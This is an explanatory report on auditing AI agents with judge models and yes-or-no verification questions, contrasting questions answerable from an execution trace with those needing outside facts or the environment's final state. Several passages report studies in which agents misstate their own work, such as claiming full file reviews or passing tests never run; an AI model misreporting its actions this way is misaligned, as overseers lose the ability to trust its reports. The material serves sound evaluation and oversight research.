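# Factual and logical verification questions in auditing AI agents

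## Agents, execution traces and verification questions

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as web search, files or code. It is usually built around a language model, a program that generates text. The model picks a tool, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to pick its next step, until it writes a final answer. Companies use agents to repair software, change flight bookings, compile research and operate office programs. Auditing an agent means finding out, after the run, whether it did what the task required. Auditors often split this into small yes-or-no questions. Some can be answered from the record of the run alone, and others require outside facts or files.

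From here on, this report uses an invented example. An agent must look up the populations of three towns, A, B and C, save them to a file and report their mean. It finds a number for each town, saves a file and reports a mean of 45,200.

| | Number the agent recorded | Official figure |
|---|---|---|
| Town A | 41,200 | 41,200 |
| Town B | 38,500 | 35,800 |
| Town C | 52,900 | 52,900 |
| Correct mean of the column | 44,200 | 43,300 |

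The agent made two separate mistakes. It miscalculated the mean of its three numbers, which is 44,200. It also had the wrong number for B, so correct arithmetic would still not have given the true mean of 43,300.

### What a trace records

An execution trace, or trace, is the stored record of a run. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms for this record, which includes the agent's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) converts traces from different products into one format with three parts: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the list of tools with the inputs each accepts, and the messages in order. In the three-towns example, the messages would include the user's request, every search and its results, the call that saved the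 file, and the final answer of 45,200.

Traces are too long and numerous for people to read them all, which is the practical reason for automating the audit. The logs in *Auto-Eval Judge* (Bhonsle, Dutta et al., 2025) generally ran to more than 2,000 lines for a single task, and a company with agents in service can produce thousands of traces a day.

Even a complete trace leaves out the state of the environment when the run ends. Anthropic calls this state the outcome and distinguishes it from the transcript. A booking agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. In the towns example, the trace contains the call that saved the file but not the file as it stands afterwards.

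### The judge and its single score

A judge is the system that assesses an agent's run. It is usually another language model, which receives the task, some material from the run and grading instructions. A judge needs the task to grade reliably. *AgentHorizon* (2026), which tested judges on long computer-use runs, had the model Qwen 3.6 27B grade full runs without the user's instruction. The model rated 98.9% of them successful, and the rate was the same for runs that matched their task and runs that the experimenters had swapped in from another task.

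The simplest judge returns one verdict on the whole run. For the three towns, the correct verdict is "fail", but a developer can't tell from it whether to fix the arithmetic or the choice of sources. A passing verdict can be worse, because it can hide errors. Suppose the agent's slip had taken 900 off the mean instead of adding 1,000. The agent would then have reported 43,300, the true mean, and a check of the answer alone would have passed the run despite its two errors.

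*AgentLens* (2026) examined 1,136 coding runs that had passed their tests and classed 122 of them (10.7%) as "lucky passes", meaning that the patch was correct but the process behind it was weak. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three models from 2025 on τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail customer-service tasks. It found that 27–78% of the reported successes involved a violation, such as misstating or breaching a policy. The range is wide, and a language model (GPT-5) made the underlying judgements. The paper's manual review of 131 cases also found faults in the benchmark itself. Still, even 27% would be a large share of the reported successes.

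Sharma and colleagues describe one such run. A customer with seven flight reservations asks an agent to find the scheduling conflicts and cancel the duplicates. The agent cancels the right two, the database ends in the correct state, and the run scores a perfect 1.0 on the benchmark. But the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade, and it never looked the reservations up again to confirm the cancellations. The second criticism is weaker, because the airline's rules did not require a re-check. The re-check was a step in a sensible plan that the auditing tool had predicted for the task.

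Anthropic warns in its guide against tests that insist on a particular sequence of steps. Agents regularly find valid routes that nobody anticipated, so these tests tend to be brittle, and Anthropic generally prefers to grade what the agent produced. The advice is sound, but some tasks do require a particular process. If a user asks an agent to *look up* three populations, three plausible numbers are not enough, and an auditor may fairly check that the agent looked them up.

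A single score can also understate an agent's ability. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where the grader had, among other faults, rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after Anthropic's staff fixed such bugs and gave the model a less restrictive set-up. Finding the bugs required looking at individual judgements, because the 42% alone didn't show them.

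### Why auditors ask yes-or-no questions

A verification question is a yes-or-no question that the judge must answer about one requirement of the task. "Did the agent find the populations and average them correctly?" covers two requirements, so it has no clear answer when the agent found the populations but averaged them incorrectly. Bhonsle and colleagues therefore instruct the model that writes their questions to cover one requirement per question, stick to what the task explicitly asks, and avoid nested questions that need several steps of reasoning.

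Splitting the judgement into smaller ones makes disagreements easier to trace. When two judges return opposite overall verdicts, nobody can see where they disagreed. *SESSE* (2026), a method for breaking one judgement into many, adds that a person or a second model can re-check one small answer without repeating the rest. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) similarly criticises numerical scores because a single number gives no reasons or diagnosis.

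Fixed questions also make judges more consistent. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical research questions, first had language models grade answers on a few abstract dimensions. The correlation between different judges' scores was 0.35, and it rose to 0.82 when the judges used a checklist frozen before grading began. These figures measure agreement between models, not with human experts, and the models can agree on a wrong grade.

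*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judge models catch errors in reports for an agent task, inspecting a simulated cloud system for security problems. The test used 24 correct reports and 48 with a planted flaw. When asked for one free-form verdict, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every correct report, but it also passed every report that had missed a real problem. Two other Claude models passed 75% and 83% of the reports that had missed a problem. The prompt had not told the judge to check for completeness. When given six hand-written yes-or-no checks per environment, Sonnet caught every flawed report and still passed 95.8% of the correct ones.

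In the same experiment, when a model wrote the checks, twelve per environment, the judge again caught every flaw but passed only 4.2% of the correct reports. Most of the checks that wrongly failed reports required things the task had never requested, for example "does the report recommend disabling anonymous access?" In the towns audit, a similar question might be whether the agent gave the year of each census. That sounds reasonable, but an agent could do everything the user wanted and still fail it.

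Splitting a judgement into separate checks does not always improve accuracy. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared item-by-item checking with a single overall judgement, under matched instructions, for deciding whether a reference text supports an answer. On QAMPARI, where answers are long lists, the single judgement was 1.75 to 7 percentage points more accurate, and cheaper. On another dataset, item-by-item checking was at least as accurate for every judge. Verification questions are useful in auditing more because they show which requirement failed than because they reliably improve accuracy.

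### Four questions about the three towns

An auditor of the towns run might ask:

- Did the agent open a source for each town before answering?
- Is the reported mean right for the numbers the agent recorded?
- Are the recorded numbers true?
- Does the saved file hold the three rows?

The list of tool calls in the trace shows whether the agent opened its sources. The judge has to find the calls, match them to the towns and check that they came before the final answer. Checking the mean also requires only the trace, but reading it is not enough. Someone must add 41,200, 38,500 and 52,900, divide by three, and see that the result is 44,200, not the reported 45,200.

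The judge cannot learn from the trace that B has 35,800 inhabitants. If the agent opened a web page that gave 38,500, the trace accurately records a false number, and the judge needs an official source to discover the error. A careful auditor would ask about each town separately, so that the answers for A and C could be "yes". To check the file, the judge must open it, because the call that saved it shows only that the agent tried to save it.

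### What the judge can see

A judge's designers decide what it can see, which determines how many of the four questions it can answer. A judge given only the final answer has the number 45,200 and whatever the agent reported about its work. It has no record of the sources, no recorded numbers to average and no file. Bhonsle and colleagues used such a judge as their baseline, partly because full logs might not have fitted into the model's input.

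An agent's own report is a poor substitute for its execution trace. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve recent models file-review jobs and compared the final reports with the traces. They counted a file as covered if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent. By that lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file.

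Agents also misreport smaller tasks. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) quotes an agent's report, "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had searched the test files but never run them. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints, one user learned that an agent that had reported updating all 15 files had missed one. The study counted 679 cases in which an agent misrepresented its actions.

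A judge that reads the trace can catch many of these. It can check whether the towns agent opened its sources and whether the mean follows from the recorded numbers. The judge must not treat the agent's statements as proof, however. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) counts only tool outputs and file contents shown in the log as evidence, and lets the judge abstain when the log does not settle an item. Anthropic likewise recommends letting a judge answer "Unknown" so that it is less likely to invent an answer.

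Reading the trace also changes what a judge's "yes" means. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared two judges. One saw the question, the tool trace and the answer, and decided whether the trace supported every factual claim. The other saw only the question and the answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. A trace can support a wrong answer, as with town B, where a page in the trace may support the incorrect figure of 38,500.

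A judge with its own tools can gather information that the trace lacks. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two gaps that call for such a judge: conditions in the environment that the log never captured, and facts missing from both the log and the judge's own knowledge. In the towns example, the saved file is a gap of the first kind and B's population is one of the second. In a simple example of the first kind from *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), an agent exports a document as a PDF, and the judge checks that the PDF exists, opens it and compares its contents with the source.

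In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much tools help models judge agents' work. They collected 516 agent runs on search, file, database and office tasks, restored the final state of the environment where the task had changed it, and had the same models judge the runs with and without tools. They scored the judges by F1, which is out of 100 here and falls both when a judge passes bad work and when it rejects good work. With tools, GPT-5 mini rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but under 2 on database tasks. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with them, so a better model can make up for some missing tools.

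Other comparisons are less favourable. *AgentHorizon* reports that tools helped some judges and left others unaffected. A survey by You and colleagues found that judges that carry out active checks were not consistently better at choosing between two fixed answers. On one such benchmark, JudgeBench, the best of them scored 66.7% and the best ordinary judge scored 67.7%. But that test gives a judge little to look for, and the survey cautions that it only partly captures the value of seeking evidence. The towns example is different because the judge can find out only by opening the file.

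It therefore helps to establish what kind of evidence a question needs before giving it to a judge. Bhonsle and colleagues introduced two labels for this purpose in an August 2025 paper. A factual question, such as whether B has 38,500 inhabitants, requires knowledge of the world that the trace does not contain. A logical question, such as whether the agent opened its sources or averaged its numbers correctly, can be answered from the trace alone, though doing so may take computation. The question about the saved file fits neither label well, and their judge could not inspect such a file because it reads only a single log. Questions like this, about the state of files, databases or screens after the run, can be called "state questions".

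## What separates a factual question from a logical one

Bhonsle and colleagues have a language model classify each verification question as factual or logical before their judge tries to answer it. They define a factual question as requiring "external world knowledge" or "previously acquired domain understanding" that cannot be inferred from the trace. The judge can answer a logical question from the trace alone, though it may need a tool, such as a calculator or an interpreter that runs code the judge writes.

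The same model then divides logical questions into "reasoning" and "coding". Reasoning questions require inference over the record, sometimes in several steps, and coding questions require writing, running or analysing code. The label depends on how the question is answered, so a question about code can still be a reasoning question. In one printed example, an agent had written a Python function that fills the gaps in a table and draws a chart. The judge classed the question of which library displayed the chart as reasoning, and answered it by reading the code. Checking the mean in the three-towns run could fall under either label, since simple arithmetic is enough for three numbers but the same check on three thousand would require code.

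The name "logical" is slightly misleading. Philosophers call a statement logically true if it could not have been false, like "either it rained or it didn't". But the agent could have opened a source for town B or skipped that step, and reasoning alone can't establish which it did. The question counts as logical only because it concerns the run and the trace records the answer, so "answerable from the record" would be a plainer label.

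### When a record settles the answer

Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, gives an exact test for whether a record settles a question. Let *z* be a run, including the true state of the world around it. Let *q*(*z*) be the part that an observer gets to see, such as the trace, and let *f*(*z*) be the correct answer to the question. A checker that sees only the observation is a function *h* from observations to answers. It never errs if, for every possible run,

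*f*(*z*) = *h*(*q*(*z*)).

Huang's Proposition 1 is that a checker that sees only the observation can always answer correctly if and only if any two runs with the same observation also have the same correct answer.

To prove this, first suppose an error-free checker exists, and take two runs that give it the same observation. Because its input is the same, it returns the same answer for both, and since it never errs, both runs must have the same correct answer. Conversely, suppose that runs with the same observation always have the same correct answer. Then a table listing that answer for every possible observation is an error-free checker.

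When the condition fails, some pair of runs will defeat any checker. Here is such a pair for town B:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Figure on the page the agent opened | 38,500 | 38,500 |
| Figure the agent recorded | 38,500 | 38,500 |
| True population | 35,800 | 38,500 |
| Did the agent record the figure on the page? | Yes | Yes |
| Does town B have 38,500 inhabitants? | No | Yes |

The two traces are identical. A checker that sees only the trace can answer the question about the page correctly in both runs, but any answer it gives about the population will be wrong in one of them. Guessing doesn't help, because if the checker says "yes" with probability *p*, it is right with probability *p* in Run 2 and 1 − *p* in Run 1, an average of one half for any *p*.

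A judge built on a language model has knowledge from its training, so it is not quite such a checker. If that knowledge includes the population of town B, the judge can answer without a web search. The question is still factual because the knowledge came from outside the trace, and the definition covers this case with the phrase "previously acquired domain understanding". However, the figure from training may be old or wrong.

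### What the record shows and what is true

Huang's running example comes from a simulated telecom help desk, where an agent must not restore a phone line whose contract has ended. An auditor could check this rule using either of two kinds of predicate. An event predicate is a property of the recorded messages, tool calls and results, such as "a returned record has shown that the contract ended." A world predicate is a property of the environment's true state, such as "the contract has ended."

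A contract's true state can differ from what the trace shows. If the customer renewed an hour ago and the database updates overnight, the record will show that the contract has ended when it is still running. If the agent never looked up the line, the contract may have ended without any record of it in the trace. Huang notes that the trace and the true state match only under assumptions about how fresh and available the records are. An auditor can therefore tell from the trace alone whether the agent restored a line after seeing that its contract had ended, but not whether the contract really had ended. Huang's list of audit obligations marks the rule about the true state as unaddressed, because none of the paper's checkers reads that state.

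A world predicate covers both the population of town B and the contents of the saved file. State questions therefore fail Huang's test as factual questions do, although their missing evidence is in the agent's own workspace rather than a census.

Even checking an event predicate depends on the quality of the log. If the trace contains a call that opened a page about town B, the agent opened the page, provided that the log is genuine. If the trace contains no such call, we can conclude that the agent never opened the page only if the log captures every call. A "no" based on a missing entry therefore rests on a stronger assumption than a "yes" based on a recorded one. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) raises the problem of missing entries for the phases of a run, such as retries and approvals. Its measure of how many phases a log covers cannot by itself separate "did not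 occur" from "occurred but was not recorded". The assumption that the log is genuine is also often unprotected, since only two of the agent auditing approaches compared in the paper made tampering with the records detectable.

### Missing information and missing computation

The table in Huang's proof would need a row for every possible trace, so nobody could write it out. Huang calls the proposition "an existence claim, not a computability claim". It establishes that the trace determines an answer, but not how hard the answer is to work out.

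A question can therefore be difficult either because the trace lacks the necessary information or because the answer is hard to work out from it. A judge that accepts 45,200 as the mean of the three recorded numbers had all the information it needed but miscalculated. If the trace contained 40,000 rows, the question about their mean would still be logical, though a language model that only read through them would probably get it wrong. In an extreme case, an auditor asks whether a program written by the agent stops on every possible input. The code in the trace determines the answer, but no procedure can answer this question correctly for all programs, because the halting problem is undecidable.

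A judge that accepts 38,500 as the population of town B may have reasoned perfectly but lacked the fact. Code, more time or a stronger model can make up for missing computation. Of these, only a stronger model might help with missing information, because it may remember more facts. A web search for the mean of three recorded numbers is wasted. Having the judge think for longer about a population it doesn't know is arguably worse, since it will probably produce a guess with a long justification.

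Bhonsle and colleagues' split between reasoning and coding lies entirely on the computation side. Neither label implies that the trace lacks anything.

### How a question changes sides

Whether a question is logical depends on what someone chose to log. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. An auditor can see from this log that the agent called the database, but can't tell whether it looked up the right customer, which a trace would normally show.

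They prove a general version of the point for what they call structural policies, which are rules that a machine can check, such as one requiring a user's approval before the agent uses a certain tool. A check of such a rule has three possible results: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. If the rule depends on a field, such as the approver's name, that none of the relevant entries has, the result is always the third, however many events the log contains. They concede that this is "not a deep result", but in practice it means that leaving one field out of a log's format can make a whole class of rules uncheckable.

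Omissions on this scale are normal. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, lists the fields that a record of a call to an AI model should have. The document, still marked as in development, requires the names of the operation and the model's provider, and recommends counts of the tokens (chunks of text) that went in and out. Messages, system instructions and tool definitions are recorded only if the developer opts in. Logging software may also let users filter or shorten the messages, which are likely to contain personal data, according to the document. If the towns agent's developer had kept to the defaults, the records of its model calls would show that the calls happened and how many tokens they used, but not the three numbers needed to check the mean.

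The class also depends on who is looking, and when. Huang distinguishes three observers:

- The agent, at the moment of a decision, has only the text in its context.
- A gate, which is software that allows or blocks a tool call before it runs, sees that context and the proposed call.
- An assessor who arrives afterwards has the completed log, and sometimes extra information that the agent never saw, such as a benchmark's list of planted faults.

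"Did the agent run a diagnostic after every repair?" is a logical question for the assessor. A gate can't answer it at the moment of the repair, because any diagnostic would come later. But the assessor doesn't always have more information than the gate. The assessor can work out what was in the agent's context at a given step only if the log allows a reconstruction. If the software drops old messages from the context to save space and nobody logs which ones, the assessor can't tell whether a user's correction was still there when the agent ignored it.

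Finally, small changes in wording can move a question across the line:

| Question | Does the trace settle it? |
|---|---|
| Did the agent record 38,500 for town B? | Yes |
| Did the page, as returned to the agent, give 38,500? | Yes, if the log holds the page's text |
| Does that page give 38,500 now? | No, the page may have changed since the run |
| Did the agent find the population of town B? | No, "find" implies that the number is right |
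| Does town B have 38,500 inhabitants? | No |

The question with "find" is the easiest to misread because it sounds like a question about what the agent did, but "find" also implies that the result is true. "Identify" and "determine" have the same implication. Bhonsle and colleagues' judge classified a question about whether the agent had "identified" a city as logical. An auditor who only wants to know whether the agent wrote something down should ask that, and ask separately whether it is true.

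Rewording a rule can also let a different observer check it. Huang first states the telecom rule looking forward: once a record has shown an ended contract, the agent never restores that line. When the record appears, nobody can yet know whether the agent will comply. Huang then restates the rule looking back: whenever the agent restores a line, no record up to that point has shown an ended contract. The two statements always agree on a completed run, but a gate can enforce the backward-looking one, as long as it has kept the earlier records, because everything relevant has already happened when the agent proposes the call.

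### Faithfulness to a source and factual truth

Researchers who study hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent statements that are false or unsupported, draw a similar distinction between faithful statements, which agree with a given source, and factual ones, which agree with the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) traces how the meaning of "hallucination" changed. The word first described machine translations unrelated to the original text. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if true, and later researchers used it for false statements in general.

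An answer can pass a factual check and fail a logical one. In Liu and colleagues' example, a model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, which is true but contradicts the passage. Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who calls an output a hallucination should first specify the "reference world" for the check, the part of it that the model could see, and which source takes precedence if two conflict. The proposal also applies to verification questions. The reference world is the trace for a logical question and the outside world for a factual one. If a page in the trace lists town B's population as 38,500 and the census lists it as 35,800, the question should make clear which figure to use.

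Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formally define the two standards in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. An answer is unfaithful to a reference text if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. It is factually incorrect if it contains a claim that the reference contradicts, or a specific claim, such as a date or a name, that is untrue. The definitions depend on the difference between failing to support a claim and contradicting it. If the towns agent adds that town A has a cathedral, and nothing in the trace mentions one, the answer to "Does the trace support this?" is no, but "Is this true?" remains open.

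Their experiment shows that a judge's verdicts can depend heavily on which standard it is told to apply. A human annotator labelled 900 answers to general-knowledge questions by factual correctness, and language models then judged the same answers under different instructions. In one batch of 300 answers by Mistral-7B, a small model, the annotator accepted 147. GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of those 147 when the instructions stressed faithfulness to the reference. When they stressed factual correctness, it rejected only 40, though it also passed 17 answers that the annotator had rejected. Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed, wrongly rejecting 28 answers under the first instructions and 24 under the second, so models differ in how strictly they read the same prompt. A control test with GPT-5-mini showed that the improvement came from the change of standard, not from the longer, more structured prompt. The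 references in these datasets are very short, so almost any added detail goes beyond them. A full trace would support more of what an agent writes, so the gap between the two standards would probably be smaller.

Such benchmarks normally use a vetted answer as the reference, and the typical mismatch is a true claim that the reference lacks. Agent traces add the opposite problem of a false claim that is faithful to the trace, as with town B. Bhonsle and colleagues describe a real case in which the log appeared to support a wrong answer. The task was to name the first paper by someone who co-wrote a 2015 study of pie menus. Their judge passed the run because it relied on the log, although the agent's answer did not match the known correct one.

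Faithfulness also applies to an agent's actions. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an action unfaithful if it conflicts with the task's instructions, the history of the run or what the agent has just observed. An example is clicking a button that the page does not contain. They point out that tools for scoring text against outside facts cannot check this directly, because it depends on the context of the action. In the button example, a judge needs the recorded page. *HAD* (2025), which classifies hallucinations into eleven types, similarly describes faithfulness errors as ones that a checker can find "without relying on external factual information". That is close to Bhonsle and colleagues' definition of a logical question. However, logical questions are a broader class, because they need not concern a statement by the agent. For example, a checker can use the trace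 to determine whether the agent opened its sources before answering, or whether it made four tool calls or five.

### How much background knowledge to allow

The distinction faces the objection that nobody can read a trace without outside knowledge. To see that the agent "opened a source", a judge must understand English and recognise a web request. Bhonsle and colleagues invite this objection by defining factual questions as those that need "previously acquired domain understanding". Applied strictly, that definition would leave hardly any logical questions. In their Python example, one question is whether the function returned the chart as an "Axes" object. The code returns the output of the heatmap function in seaborn, a charting library. Only someone who knows seaborn can tell that this output is an Axes object, yet the judge treated the question as logical.

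The best way to separate factual questions from logical ones is to draw the line relative to an agreed stock of common knowledge. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo et al., 2025) does this for summaries. It treats knowledge of language, including grammar, meaning and ordinary usage, as part of every document, and keeps knowledge of the world separate. A summary sentence is supported if the document alone implies it, and "Out-Dependent" if the document implies it only in combination with world knowledge.

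Examples from Ding and colleagues show that a small change in wording can make a summary impossible to verify without outside knowledge. One article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and a summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. Golf fans will see a paraphrase, but other readers would have to learn that the tournament's winner receives a green jacket. Another article reports "another explosion" at a plant in July 2013, which a summary calls the "last" explosion. To confirm that, a reader would have to know that none has happened since. Ding and colleagues labelled about 9% of 2,044 sentences Out-Dependent. The sentences came from summaries of short documents, and the share among questions about agents could be quite different, but 9% is too large to ignore.

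Huang's test can accommodate the reply if it compares only those runs sharing a trace in which the agreed common knowledge holds, instead of all conceivable runs that share the trace. If the common knowledge includes seaborn's manual, the comparison excludes runs in which the heatmap function returns something other than an Axes object, and the question about the Axes object becomes logical. Adding to the common knowledge makes more questions logical. If it included the census, even the population of town B would become a logical question, and the distinction would no longer be useful.

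The line between factual and logical questions is partly a choice, which an auditor has to make before sorting any questions, but it need not be arbitrary. Language, arithmetic and the documentation of the agent's tools are sensible candidates for the stock of background knowledge, because they change slowly and a competent judge rarely gets them wrong. Town populations are poor candidates because they change faster and judges get them wrong more often.

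The auditor should also write the stock down, since language models do not reliably observe such a limit on their own. Ding and colleagues gave several models, including GPT-5, their label definitions and had them classify the sentences. All of the models missed many or most of the Out-Dependent sentences, usually by labelling them as supported. Ding and colleagues suspect that the models supply the missing information from memory without detecting that it is not in the document.

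## Sorting questions and sending each to a checker

Routing means classifying each verification question and deciding which checker receives it. An auditor with four questions can do this by hand, but a company that audits thousands of runs a day has to leave it to software, usually a language model. Bhonsle and colleagues built such a model into their judge, Auto-Eval Judge, and describe the judge's stages in enough detail to show where routing can go wrong.

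### How Auto-Eval Judge prepares a question

The judge first uses a language model to write a short list of yes-or-no questions from the task description. A second model call deletes questions that repeat others or have little to do with the task, but some bad questions remain. For example, one task cast the agent as the vampire hunter Van Helsing and sent it to investigate a village. The judge's questions included whether the agent had travelled there and had tried to chase the vampire home, which can't be checked from a software agent's log.

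The judge then makes the agent's log searchable, because most of a long log is irrelevant to any one question. It cuts the log into chunks of 300 tokens (roughly 200 words) and has a language model summarise each one. The summaries help because logs mix code, web-page markup and plain text. Bhonsle and colleagues found that searching the summaries worked much better than searching the raw chunks.

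For each question, a small ranking model compares the question with every summary, and the judge keeps the chunks that score above a threshold. A language model then copies out the exact passages relevant to the question. Bhonsle and colleagues call these passages "proofs", but the term is too strong because some of them come from the agent's plan and describe things it had not yet done.

Retrieval can leave out evidence that a checker needs to answer a logical question. The full trace of the three-towns run has enough information to check the mean, but if the ranking model gives a low score to the chunk with town C's figure, the checker receives only the other two figures and can't compute the mean. The question is still logical relative to the whole trace, but the checker needs more than the retrieved passages to answer it.

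### Labels and dispatch

Two further model calls label the question, first as factual or logical and then, if it is logical, as reasoning or coding. Another call assesses whether the passages are sufficient to answer it. If they aren't, the judge searches more of the log. The question and its passages then go to a checker, whose minimum abilities depend on the label:

| First label | Second label | What the checker needs |
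|---|---|---|
| Factual | None | Web browsing, reasoning |
| Logical | Reasoning | Reasoning |
| Logical | Coding | Writing code, a computer terminal, reading files, reasoning |

Factual and coding questions go to Magentic-One, a team of agents that includes a planner, a programmer, a web browser and a place to run code. A reasoning question goes to a language model in one call, because Bhonsle and colleagues believe that such questions gain nothing from a multi-step plan. After all the questions are answered, a final call takes the answers, the task and the passages as input and returns a single "yes" or "no" for the run.

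The table has no row for state questions. The classifier must still label a question such as whether the saved file holds the three rows as "factual" or "logical". The best available label is probably "coding", since the coding checker can read files, but the judge can give that checker only the log. Bhonsle and colleagues plan to add a module that inspects files. The classifier has no "can't tell" label, so it has to guess when a question is unclear.

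Another weakness is that Magentic-One was also the agent under audit in the experiments. If it relied on a bad web page while doing the task, it may well find and rely on the same page while checking the work.

### The specimens in St. Petersburg

Bhonsle and colleagues show the judge's work on one task from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general AI assistants. The task is to name the city where the Vietnamese specimens described by Kuznetzov were eventually deposited, according to a 2010 paper by Nedoshivina. The answer must be only the city's name, without abbreviations. The agent answered "St. Petersburg", and the judge wrote three questions.

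The first question was whether the agent had given a city name, and the judge said yes. The second was whether the name was free of abbreviations, and the judge said no, because "St." is short for "Saint". The final verdict was "no" because of the second answer.

The third question was whether the agent had identified the city where the specimens were deposited. The judge labelled it "logical" and "reasoning", so it went to a single model call with no web access. The passage the judge had retrieved states that all of Kuznetzov's material from Vietnam is "now deposited in the collection of ZISP", but doesn't name a city. The judge answered yes on the grounds that ZISP is in St. Petersburg, a fact about the world that the model supplied from memory.

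The label on the first question is defensible for the whole log but wrong for the passage that the judge relied on. The judge had also retrieved a catalogue title from the same log, and that title places the Zoological Institute in St. Petersburg. A reader who saw both passages and recognised the abbreviation could name the city without outside help. Even with the whole log, the word "identified" makes the answer depend partly on whether the sources are right.

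The sufficiency check should have flagged the passage as insufficient, since it doesn't mention a city. The model may have filled in the city without detecting that it was missing, as Ding and colleagues suspected their model did. The mistake did no harm because ZISP is in St. Petersburg. With a more obscure institute, the same call could have produced a confident guess.

### Code that the judge read but did not run

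The other printed example, from the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, is the function mentioned earlier that fills the gaps in a table and draws a chart. Every printed question about it is labelled "logical" and "reasoning", and none is labelled "coding", which would have brought in a terminal. In its reasons, the judge cites lines of the program but never mentions any output, so it appears to have read the code without running it.

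A judge can find out which library drew the chart by reading the code, but reading is weaker evidence that the function works. The task tells the agent to standardise the numeric columns of a table, which suggests that some tables also have text columns. The agent's function tries to average and rescale every column, so it would crash on a table with text columns. One test run on such a table would reveal the problem, but a judge that checks whether the right lines are present can easily miss it.

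### What the results show about routing

Bhonsle and colleagues compared their Auto-Eval Judge with a baseline GPT-4o judge that saw only the agent's final output. On 42 GAIA tasks, Auto-Eval Judge agreed with the human evaluation on 26 (61.90%) and the baseline on 24 (57.14%). On 38 BigCodeBench tasks, the figures were 28 (73.68%) and 24 (63.16%). The standard error of an accuracy near 60% on 42 tasks is about 7.5 percentage points, which is larger than Auto-Eval Judge's 4.8-point lead on GAIA.

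Some of the BigCodeBench figures are also inconsistent. According to the paper, 28 of the 38 runs succeeded and 10 failed. The baseline's reported recall, the share of successful runs that it passed, is 100%, so it must have judged at least 28 runs correctly. That would make its accuracy at least 73.7%, but the paper reports 63.16%. The reported specificity, the share of failed runs that a judge rejected, is 33.33% for both judges, which is impossible with ten failures because a third of ten is not a whole number.

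The baseline's recall, specificity and precision (the share of passed runs that had really succeeded) fit only one split of 38 runs, which is 26 successes and 12 failures. The table compares the reported figures with those that follow from this split:

| | Baseline, reported | Baseline, 26/12 split | Auto-Eval Judge, reported | Auto-Eval Judge, 26/12 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.16% | 78.95% | 73.68% | 73.68% |
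| Precision | 76.47% | 76.47% | 92.31% | 75.00% |
| Recall | 100.00% | 100.00% | 92.30% | 92.31% |
| Specificity | 33.33% | 33.33% | 33.33% | 33.33% |

This reconstruction changes only one figure per judge. If it is right, the baseline judged 30 runs correctly and Auto-Eval Judge, the more elaborate system, judged 28 correctly. The reconstruction is a guess, and the error may be elsewhere. Even on the published split, though, a judge that passed all 38 runs without reading them would score 73.68%, the same as Auto-Eval Judge.

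The GAIA figures have a milder problem. The paper reports 21 successes and 21 failures, and Auto-Eval Judge's accuracy, recall and specificity fit that split, but the baseline's figures fit 23 successes and 19 failures. Both accuracies could be correct, but Bhonsle and colleagues may not have scored the two judges against the same labels.

These results don't measure how well routing works. The paper doesn't report how often the classifier chose the right label, or any result for a version without routing. The closest test is the change from version 1b to version 1c, which upgraded the component that labels questions, checks the passages and dispatches them. On an early set of 10 GAIA tasks, the number of correct verdicts rose from six to seven. On 11 BigCodeBench tasks, it rose from five to six, because the new version recognised two more successes but missed the one failure that the old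 version had caught. The upgrade changed a whole component, so even these one-task gains can't be credited to better labels.

### Other ways to choose a tool

Auto-Eval Judge lets a label decide which tools a question gets. In their survey, You and colleagues distinguish four ways in which judges select tools:

- **Fixed rule.** A label, such as the type of question, decides which tool to use.
- **Evidence-triggered.** The judge reasons from what it has and calls a tool only if the evidence looks too thin.
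- **Observation-guided.** The result of one tool call shapes the next check.
- **Active probing.** The judge runs a new test, or acts in the agent's environment, to produce evidence that it did not have before.

For town B, a judge with a fixed rule searches the web for the population whatever the trace contains, because the question is factual. An evidence-triggered judge may stop at the page in the trace that gave 38,500, because that evidence looks adequate. It is weakest when a trace supports a false answer, which is when an outside check is most useful. An observation-guided judge that found 35,800 in one source and 38,500 in another could then check which year each figure describes. Active probing suits the charting function, which a judge could run on a table with a text column.

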